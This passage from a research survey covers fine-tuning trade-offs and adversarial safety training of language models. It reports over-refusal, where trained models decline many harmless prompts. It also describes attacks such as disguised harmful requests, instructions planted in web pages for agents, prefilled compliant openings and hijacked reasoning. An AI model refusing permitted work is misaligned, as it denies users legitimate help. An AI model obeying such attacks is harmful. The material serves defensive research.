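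The kind of attack used in training also affects accuracy under distribution shift. Training on substituted words instead of altered embeddings lowered this accuracy on SST-2 from 91.8% to 90.9%, and adding ROAST's selective updates lowered it to 90.5%. Altinisik and colleagues had earlier found that training on substituted words lowered accuracy on shifted reviews.

### How an average can hide a loss

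Kim and colleagues rank the methods by a score that combines five measures. The first three are accuracy on familiar, shifted and adversarial data. The fourth is calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The fifth is anomaly detection, scored as the percentage chance that the model is more confident about a random familiar text than about a random text that doesn't belong to the task, such as a newsgroup post given to a sentiment classifier.

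These measures have different scales, so Kim and colleagues convert each into a relative improvement,

$$\Delta=\frac{s-s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{perfect}}-s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

and average the five. A gain of one point therefore counts for more when ordinary fine-tuning is already close to perfect. Their results for GPT2-large, a 2019 model that generates text, show what can happen:

| Measure on SST-2 | Ordinary | ROAST | Relative improvement |
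|---|---:|---:|---:|
| familiar accuracy | 94.99 | 95.03 | +1% |
| shifted accuracy | 84.33 | 81.91 | −15% |
| adversarial accuracy | 62.38 | 64.96 | +7% |
| calibration error (lower is better) | 8.01 | 8.52 | −6% |
| anomaly detection | 95.30 | 97.16 | +40% |
| **average** | | | **+5%** |

ROAST made this model worse on shifted data and less well calibrated, but its average is still +5% because anomaly detection improved by 1.9 points. Without that measure, the average would be −3.5%. RIFT's average on SST-2 is also positive, at +3.3%, although it made 27% more errors on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning.

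The choice of parameters also looks more important in the averages than in the accuracies. On SST-2, ROAST averages 18.4% and the version that ignores parameter importance averages 14.9%. Almost all of the difference comes from accuracy on familiar data, 96.87% against 96.22%, a gap of about six of the 872 sentences in the validation set. On MNLI, about nine-tenths of ROAST's lead over that version comes from anomaly detection. Kim and colleagues also used validation data to choose each method's settings, which favours methods with many settings to try.

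They also report average ranks as a check, and ROAST has the best at 2.7, followed by weight consolidation at 4.4. Ranking removes differences in scale between the measures, but a good rank on one measure can still offset a poor rank on another. A developer whose classifier will face new kinds of review needs the score under distribution shift on its own, and may not care about anomaly detection.

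Averaging can also hide differences within a single benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of open-weight language models changed order between science and a category for art and sports. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found, across 19 language-model benchmarks, that removing questions from over-represented subjects could change overall scores substantially when models' performance was uneven. Kim and colleagues' averages over several shifted datasets can hide differences in the same way, as the poetry and HANS results show.

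### Updating the least critical layer

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RiFT, an image method with nearly the same name as RIFT that takes almost the opposite approach to ROAST. RiFT starts with an adversarially trained network and changes only the layer that matters least to robustness, to try to recover some of the accuracy the network lost on ordinary images.

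To find that layer, they measure how much damage a small change to each one could do. For layer $i$ with weights $\theta_i$, the score is

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert\,\le\,0.1\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert}\;R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)$$

where $R$ is the loss under attack and $\Delta\theta_i$ changes only that layer. In a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, the worst change to one layer lowered accuracy under attack by 2.9 points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53. RiFT fine-tunes the layer with the lowest score on ordinary images. It then averages the old and new weights, as Wortsman and colleagues did, choosing the mixture that gains most ordinary accuracy without losing more than 0.1 points under attack.

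Results for the ResNet18 on CIFAR10, in per cent, were as follows. The shifted images have added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions.

| Fine-tuning after adversarial training | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 81.46 | 73.56 | 53.63 |
| all layers | 83.56 | 75.48 | 52.66 |
| most critical layer | 83.36 | 75.42 | 52.48 |
| least critical layer | 83.44 | 75.69 | 53.65 |

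Fine-tuning a single layer gained about two points on ordinary and shifted images, whichever layer was chosen. Choosing the least critical layer also avoided a loss of about one point under adversarial attack. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together brought that loss back, perhaps because the criticality score is calculated for each layer with the others held fixed.

The joint gains aren't strong evidence against Tsipras and colleagues' view that accurate and robust classifiers need different features, though Zhu and colleagues interpret them as evidence against it. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem concerns the best achievable classifiers on one distribution, and a network with 54% accuracy under attack may still have room to improve on every measure.

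ROAST and RiFT are consistent with each other because they start from different models. ROAST trains a pretrained model on a new task, so it favours the parameters with the most influence on that task's loss. RiFT starts with a network that already performs the task and resists attacks, so it searches for a layer that can change without losing either ability. Neither result shows which parameters to update in a large language model to preserve abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

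### Multi-goal tests of larger models

Researchers have since scored much larger models on many measures at once, though none of the tests below repeats the fourteen-method comparison. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) covers unlearning, which is fine-tuning a model to lose specified knowledge. A robust method should keep that knowledge from returning. RMU held up better than NPO when later fine-tuning used unrelated data, but NPO held up somewhat better when the data concerned the forgotten subject, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the test.

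*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) scores four parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on eleven categories of safety hazard. Across all four methods, fine-tuning did not change safety consistently. P-Tuning, which trains a set of artificial prompt embeddings, made models less safe in all eleven categories, while LoRA and (IA)³ each improved safety in six.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data, and measured changes on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, style, tool use and other abilities. Some of these tests use rephrased questions or other languages, which Thede and colleagues call robustness. Since the training was in law and medicine, these tests mostly measure retention, and none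 involves an attacker.

After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Testing only general knowledge and instruction following would have missed this loss.

Thede and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping models close to their starting point: merging their weights with the original ones, and LoRA with a low rank. Both reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. Wortsman and colleagues had found a mixture of weights that beat both of the models it combined, but they measured accuracy on familiar and shifted data for a single image task. Staying close to the base model may be a bigger drawback when a model must learn law while keeping its old abilities. Replacing the legal data with general instructions didn't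 reliably reduce forgetting.

The training method made a larger difference. Thede and colleagues compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. These averages need the same caution as ROAST's, because CapTrack counts shorter answers as forgetting. After SFT on legal data, the Gemma models' verbosity fell by 39%, which some users would welcome. But SFT also cut the Llama models' multilingual scores by up to 29%, which is much more clearly a loss.

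## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning: which forgets less

Several groups have compared how much a language model forgets under SFT, which trains it on fixed answers, and under RL, which trains it on answers it has just generated. Models usually forget less under RL. The groups disagree about why, and the newest results suggest that much of the gap came from running SFT at too high a learning rate.

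### A comparison across many settings

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open chat model, on maths, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. For maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers used in SFT. For RL they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and weights each one by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss included no penalty for distance from the base model. They measured forgetting on MMLU and five other benchmarks, which ranged from common sense to programming.

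As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' average on the six benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' average fell. In maths, even small gains from SFT came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, the losses became steep only at high accuracy. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

### Three ways to be right

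Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. These three new models are all perfectly accurate:

| New model | A | B | C | KL(new‖base), nats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| rescales A and B | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
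| always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

SFT moves the model towards the example answers. If those are always B, the model ends up in the last row, even though its most likely answer was already correct.

RL trains the model on its own answers. Out of 100 samples, about 60 are A, 10 are B and 30 are C. The reward filters out the Cs, and a model fitted to the remaining 70 answers A six-sevenths of the time, as in the first row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure converges to the accurate model with the smallest KL(new‖base).

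The proof assumes that the models belong to a simpler family than neural networks and that training fits the kept answers almost completely before drawing new ones. Practical RL takes only a step or two per batch, which favours answers that are already common. If the model in the example has one adjustable score per answer and takes very small gradient steps, by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 96% and B has 3%. Complete fitting would have left them at 85% and 14%. So real RL may end up closer to "always A" than the theorem predicts, but it stays far from "always B".

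### Distance from the base model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, KL(base‖new), averaged over inputs from the new task. Developers could measure this divergence without any data from the old tasks.

Their theorem computes the divergence with the new model first, but this law puts the base model first. With the base first, the divergence is infinite for all three models in the table, because they give C zero probability. Real models don't assign exactly zero. If each new model gives 1% to every answer that had zero, the divergences are 0.78, 0.96 and 3.25, so the models still rank in the same order.

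The main evidence comes from a small network trained on images of clothing and handwritten digits. Fine-tuning then taught it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. With about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in KL(base‖new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (measured by $R^2$). The opposite direction explained 93%, so the mismatch with the theorem matters little here. Three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, which is another reason to distrust distance between weights as a sign of forgetting. In the language models, the fit to KL(base‖new) explained only 71%.

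In this toy task, SFT forgot less than RL when trained on ideal labels. These labels come from rescaling the base model's probabilities over the correct labels, as in the first row of the table. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the answers used for training matter more than the algorithm.

### Own answers or wrong answers?

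RL's better retention could come from training on the model's own answers or from pushing down the probability of wrong ones. Lai and colleagues (2025) had proposed, in Shenfeld and colleagues' account, that learning from wrong answers was the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four methods:

| | Trains only on right answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own answers** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
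| **Fixed answers** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which train on the model's own answers, retained more than SimPO and SFT, which do not. Results were similar within each pair. The better retention therefore came from training on the model's own answers, at least on the chemistry questions, the only task in this test.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen chat models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU or a number puzzle (Countdown), then tested them on the other two tasks, competition maths and two safety benchmarks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama generated the answers for SFT. When the eight-billion-parameter Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised its MMLU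 score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' explanation differently, as a claim about how RL scales its rewards. They tested this with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does. On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE forgot as little as GRPO. On IFEval, it forgot more and learned less. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9 under REINFORCE, but gained 17.0 and lost 0.2 under GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE also gives wrong answers no weight, so neither reward scaling nor learning from wrong answers is entirely irrelevant. Both methods still forgot much less than SFT in most comparisons.

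They also removed GRPO's penalty for leaving the base model. This made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

### Why the usual intuition fails

SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the target. RL with a penalty for diverging from the base model minimises the reverse, KL(model‖target), which lets the model concentrate on part of the target. One might therefore expect SFT to keep more of the old behaviour.

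Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves in place of language models. With a single curve that had to move from an old peak to a new one, SFT forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak against 0.70 for RL. With two curves, one already covering the old peak, SFT lost 0.12 and RL almost nothing. RL moved only the spare curve, while SFT also took probability away from the curve covering the old peak. RL began to forget too when the new peak was further away.

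*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when SFT trains a mixture $\beta p_{\text{old}}+(1-\beta)p_{\text{new}}$ only on data from $p_{\text{new}}$, the loss is lowest at $\beta=0$, where the old behaviour has gone completely. But the mixture has no prompts, whereas a language model can tell a chemistry question from a request for a poem. Learning to answer the chemistry question needn't change how often it writes a poem when asked. Forgetting in real models has to come from parameters that both tasks share, and the bell curves in the mixture leave these out.

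### Where the KL law holds and where it fails

Across their two smaller models, three tasks and three training methods, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base‖new) and forgetting. For a straight-line fit, this corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.27, much lower than Shenfeld and colleagues' $R^2$ of 0.71.

The correlation is weak largely because it pools tasks whose divergences have very different scales. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 without any forgetting, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. Within each task, the correlation calculated from Chen and colleagues' published figures is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

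Even those correlations depend largely on GRPO, which has small KL divergences and little forgetting throughout. Chen and colleagues also ran Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers sampled from the base model. In four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and ordinary SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. KL divergence therefore distinguishes RL from SFT in these experiments, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two kinds of SFT will forget less.

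Another test gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger divergences correlated with more forgetting after training on the KUP dataset, but often with less forgetting after training on the BioASQ dataset. Each correlation used only six runs, so a single unusual run could have reversed it.

Self-SFT is also hard to square with the explanation. It trains on the base model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, so it should pull the model towards the first row of the A, B and C table. Yet on MMLU it moved the small Llama by 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, and lowered its score on other tasks by 34.6 points. Several passes over the same few answers, at a high learning rate, may have made those particular texts far more probable than they were under the base model. Chen and colleagues found that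 a lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. Generating new answers at the start of every pass avoided most of the forgetting and still matched SFT's accuracy on the new task, with less computation than generating them at every step, as RL does.

### Lowering the learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran four of Chen and colleagues' Llama experiments. For SFT, they first used the learning rates in that group's released code, then lower rates and smaller batches. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points, first on the trained task and then averaged over the untrained tasks.

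| Model and trained task | SFT, released settings | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared, even though the training was still SFT on another model's answers. GRPO kept some advantage. It gained more than the gentler SFT in two of the four cases, and it forgot less on both versions of the small model. But the remaining differences are a few points, down from 20 or 30.

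This objection applies less directly to Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already compared many learning rates and batch sizes. Their chemistry result still conflicts with the newer one. They report that SFT couldn't reach high accuracy without substantial forgetting, even with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. On the same dataset, Joshi and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.6 points with an average loss of only 1.4 on nine other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues list both the learning rate and the batch size that Joshi and colleagues used, so tuning alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The example answers or the tests may have differed, but nobody has rerun the original experiment to find out.

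Joshi and colleagues also found that measured forgetting depends on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks where the model writes out its answer, and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. A model may retain the knowledge but produce answers in the required form less reliably. Measuring retention only with MMLU would miss most of this damage.

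Neither the training loss nor the distance between weights predicted which runs would forget badly, so a developer has to test old abilities directly. In these experiments, testing on three benchmarks (MMLU, competition maths and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as testing on all nine.

### Learning from a teacher on the model's own answers

RL needs a way to score answers, and a single score for a long answer carries little information. On-policy distillation replaces the score with a teacher model. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

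*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced a version called SDFT, in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that can also see an example answer. The student never trains on the example itself. It learns how a model much like itself would continue the student's own text if it had seen the example. Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen, choosing each method's settings for the best sum of gain and retention:

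| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are close on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. If the developer allows a loss of at most three points on other abilities, SDFT gains 18.5 points on the exam and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. However, training with SDFT took about 1.9 times the resources, and it also forgot a great deal at high learning rates.

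*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on programming problems. When the student instead trained by SFT on text written by the same teacher, it learned less and forgot more. This comparison holds the teacher's knowledge roughly constant, so it supports the claim that the student should write the text.

A student that writes its own text can still forget if its teacher is unsuitable. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen models on maths and measured retention on seven other benchmarks. They used models that had only been through pretraining, so there was no earlier chat training to lose. For distillation, some students learned from a copy of themselves that had already gone through SFT or RL, and others from a larger pretrained model. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B,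 with accuracy changes in percentage points:

| Training | Maths | Untrained tasks | Shift in maths predictions | Shift in other predictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | 7.70 | 2.63 |
| RL | +6.5 | +0.2 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| distillation from an SFT-trained copy | +2.2 | −2.7 | 7.08 | 1.94 |
| distillation from an RL-trained copy | +6.2 | −0.2 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| distillation from Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | −2.7 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

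The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model, in hundredths of a nat. This is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each model's distribution with the average of the two distributions.

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the KL law. Distillation from Qwen3-8B changed the model's predictions on maths less than a sixth as much as RL did, but it lowered scores on untrained tasks by 2.7 points, while RL did not lower them. Across the five models, the change in predictions on the untrained tasks was a more consistent guide to forgetting. That is less surprising, because Xu and colleagues measured forgetting on those same tasks. Using this measure also gives up the law's practical advantage of needing only data from the new task.

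Their explanation is that a larger pretrained model differs from the student in its general writing style as well as in its maths, and the student learns both. To test this, they trained the larger teacher on maths before distillation. The student's changes were then more concentrated on maths, particularly when the teacher had been trained with RL.

The SFT rows need some caution because Xu and colleagues ran SFT at ten times the learning rate of the other methods. SFT also gained the most in maths on this model, so the table doesn't compare forgetting at equal gain. The distillation runs all used the same learning rate, which makes the comparison between teachers more reliable.

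### LoRA

Biderman and colleagues' (2024) main conclusion is that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues' results on legal data are consistent with this, but restricting the update doesn't guarantee retention. The Llama model that forgot heavily after training on programming solutions was also trained with LoRA. Lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning can also reduce both learning and forgetting. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether LoRA still has an advantage once developers tune both methods for retention.

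### New data for the same task

A model could forget less without generalising better to new kinds of data for the task it has learned. Chu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about this kind of generalisation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they trained models on an arithmetic card game and on finding a route through real places, and found that models trained with RL generalised to shifted versions of the tasks, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise their training data. But *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) notes that they still needed SFT first, to make the format of the model's outputs stable enough for RL.

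Later studies found similar results on other tasks. *Reasoning Before Translation* cites one on classifying documents and another on medical multiple-choice questions, where RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT on shifted data.

The main objection is that these comparisons used poor training data for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT generalises as well as RL, or better, when the data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and that many studies cited as evidence that RL generalises better measured retention instead.

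*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the data might matter so much. In its simplified model, RL succeeds on every mixture of problems, while SFT succeeds when the methods needed for the new problems were common enough in the training answers. With $K$ possible answers, this means a probability of at least $1/\log K$, or about 14% for $K$ = 1,000 with natural logarithms. In the A, B and C example, suppose that only B is right on a new version of the question. SFT on A alone does nothing to encourage B, while SFT on a mixture of both would have kept B available.

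The theory depends on RL keeping several methods in use. It models RL as learning a balanced distribution over answers, but in the A, B and C example, small gradient steps reduced B from 10% to 3%. A model trained that way would rarely try B either, so how well RL generalises may depend on how much variety remains after training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about retention. In its theory, RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples, so the result of SFT depends on how well the model that wrote the examples matches the model being trained. After SFT on examples from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot across many more tasks than a Qwen model did. The Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark outside its training.

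The tool-use results of Joshi and colleagues also bear on generalisation, because the test questions differ noticeably in distribution from the training examples. SFT and SDFT both reached 69.8% on them, up from 41.2%. There were only 97 questions, and the researchers also used them to choose the settings, so this tie is weak evidence that training on the model's own answers makes no difference. The results do show that SFT on fixed answers can improve a model substantially on shifted data while lowering its scores elsewhere by less than three points.

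## Adversarial training of chat models and agents

When developers train a classifier on attacks, the right answer is the label of the original text. A chat model writes free text, and the right response depends on where the attack comes from. If a user disguises a harmful request, the model should refuse it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a browser, also reads text that its user didn't write. If someone has planted an instruction in a web page, the agent should ignore it and still use the rest of the page, because a refusal would stop the attack but leave the user's task undone.

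Adversarial training can improve both kinds of resistance. Its main drawback is that models refuse more harmless requests and leave more tasks unfinished, which knowledge tests such as MMLU largely do not measure.

### Attacks, refusals and harmless data

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal for a chat model as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal A(x)}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\,[h(x,y)]\Big]$$

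Here $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal A(x)$ is the set of disguised versions an attacker could write, and $h(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer $y$ helps with the original request and 0 otherwise. This is the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, with the probability of harmful help in place of the classification loss.

Refusing everything would achieve this goal, so practical training adds a term for harmless requests. A typical loss is

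$$\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid\tilde x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{b}\big[L_{\text{benign}}(b)\big]$$

where $r$ is a refusal, $b$ is a harmless request and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. $L_{\text{benign}}$ can be ordinary SFT on good answers or a penalty for leaving the base model.

Programs can search for disguises by trying many wordings or added strings, but they have to run the model on each one. Latent adversarial training (LAT, 2024) alters the model's internal activations instead. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. The network turns a request $x$ into activations $f(x)$. A gradient search finds a limited change $\delta$ that makes the unwanted answer more likely, and training then raises the probability of the right answer given $f(x)+\delta$. In their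 version, each training step has 16 search steps followed by 4 updates to the model. As with altered embeddings, developers still have to test the model on real text.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes circuit breakers, another method from 2024, as steering the internal states behind harmful answers towards nonsense. They don't rely on a refusal target. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2026, again attacks through text. A language model generates a wide range of harmful requests, a local search alters them, and training makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely.

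### More resistance, fewer harmless answers

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared these methods with their own, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), on 100 harmful requests. They counted a request as broken if any of five kinds of attack succeeded. For over-refusal they used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Results in per cent were:

| Model and training | Requests broken | MMLU | Safe prompts answered |
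|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1 | 75.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 96 | 61.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 98 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

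Every model that refused more than half of the harmful requests answered at most half of the safe prompts. MMLU scores fell by at most 3.4 points. MMLU questions rarely look dangerous, so a model can refuse many prompts and still score well.

The trade-off between resisting attacks and answering safe prompts also depends on the method. On Llama, ASD was far harder to break than DAT and also answered slightly more safe prompts. On Qwen, however, ASD's extra resistance came with more refusals, most often when a harmless prompt contained an alarming word. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts that use such a word in another sense, and from 4% to 64% on prompts with figurative language. One response from the ASD model described stopping a Python process as inappropriate, then explained how to do it.

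Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, found a more severe loss when they tested LAT on Llama 2, an older chat model. The model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 24.4% to 7.7%, but its MMLU score fell by only 2.6 points. Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern after badly tuned SFT, which damaged written answers much more than multiple-choice scores.

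### Training on personality statements

Le and colleagues tried to avoid these losses by leaving harmful requests out of the training. Their method, latent personality alignment (LPA), applies LAT to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, whereas LAT normally uses thousands of harmful requests and over 150,000 harmless ones. LPA searches for changes to the model's activations that make it give the wrong response to a statement, and trains it to give the right one despite those changes, such as disagreeing with "I insult people".

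On Llama 3, LPA cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 17% to 5% and that of five kinds of disguised request to 6% or less. In Le and colleagues' own results, Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation, fell from 0.794 to 0.734, or nearly 8%. These results don't support their claim that LPA preserves usefulness, with a loss of 0.9% at worst. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because chat models often refuse them, the refusal rate was 97.3% with LPA and 99.6% with LAT.

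In a later and fuller study of the same method, Merzouk and colleagues found a much lower rate. Their LPA-trained Qwen3-8B refused 66% of these prompts, compared with 53% before training and 99% after LAT. The gap between the two studies could be due to their different base models, or to the later study training only on undesirable statements, which the model had to reject. Le and colleagues give no rate for their model before training, so it is unclear how much LPA contributed to their 97.3%.

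Even in the better result, the share of these prompts that Qwen3-8B answered fell from 47% to 34%. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, stayed close to those of the base model. Merzouk and colleagues had used such scores to decide when to stop training with both LPA and LAT. The LAT-trained model therefore passed the check on capabilities even though it refused nearly every prompt in OR-Bench-Hard.

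Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on statements with randomly shuffled answers, and on statements about traits such as artistic interest. These models eventually resisted attacks too, but only after severe losses on a short version of MMLU. Among models with an attack success rate of 5% or less, training on undesirable statements preserved at least 19% more of the MMLU score than any alternative. The content of the statements therefore mattered, though the experiments don't show that the model acquired anything like a personality.

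### Learning to recover from a bad start

SFT on a stock refusal teaches a model how to begin its answer, so it may not help if an attacker gets the model to begin differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by supplying the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Without those words, both the DAT and ASD versions of Qwen almost always refused. After eight tokens of a compliant answer, the DAT version no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied, but more often stopped or produced broken text. The ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases.

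After DAT, Qwen almost always refused with the same sentence. In 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, the DAT version produced 268 different texts, and one accounted for 99.7% of the answers. The ASD version produced 99,981 different texts. Compared with the base model, DAT also made other wordings of a refusal far less probable, while ASD made them more probable.

ASD uses on-policy distillation, with the model as its own teacher:

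1. Attack programs search for disguised requests $\tilde x$ that succeed against the current model.
2. The student answers $\tilde x$, and training uses only the answers that an automatic judge considers harmful.
3. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher for that answer, but it sees the undisguised request $x$ and, for Llama, an instruction to refuse.

With $p_0$ for the teacher, $y$ for the student's answer to an attack and $z$ for its answer to a harmless request $b$, the loss is roughly

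$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid b,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid b,z_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Both divergences put the student first. Because the student wrote the text, the teacher's corrections apply to the openings that attacks actually produce.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, after any opening, the student's probability of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the divergence summed over the rest of the answer. If $K$ is 0.02 and the teacher refuses 95% of the time, the student refuses at least 85% of the time. But $K$ grows with the length of the answer. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound is then 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem explains why the method could work,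 but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to move away from the right response. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdvChain* that a chain of reasoning could start safely and move step by step towards complying with a harmful request, or start helpfully and end in refusing a harmless one. They wrote 1,000 training examples with a deliberate mistake in the middle followed by a correction. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request and then corrects this. In the other 200, it wrongly treats a harmless request as suspicious and then continues to help.

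They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, on these examples and compared it with versions from two other safety datasets. STAR-1 has the same number of examples and RealSafe has 15 times as many. In the test of hijacked reasoning, the model had to continue from reasoning that someone had already turned towards compliance. Figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Training | Disguised requests that succeed | Hijacked reasoning that succeeds | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
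|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 26.0 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
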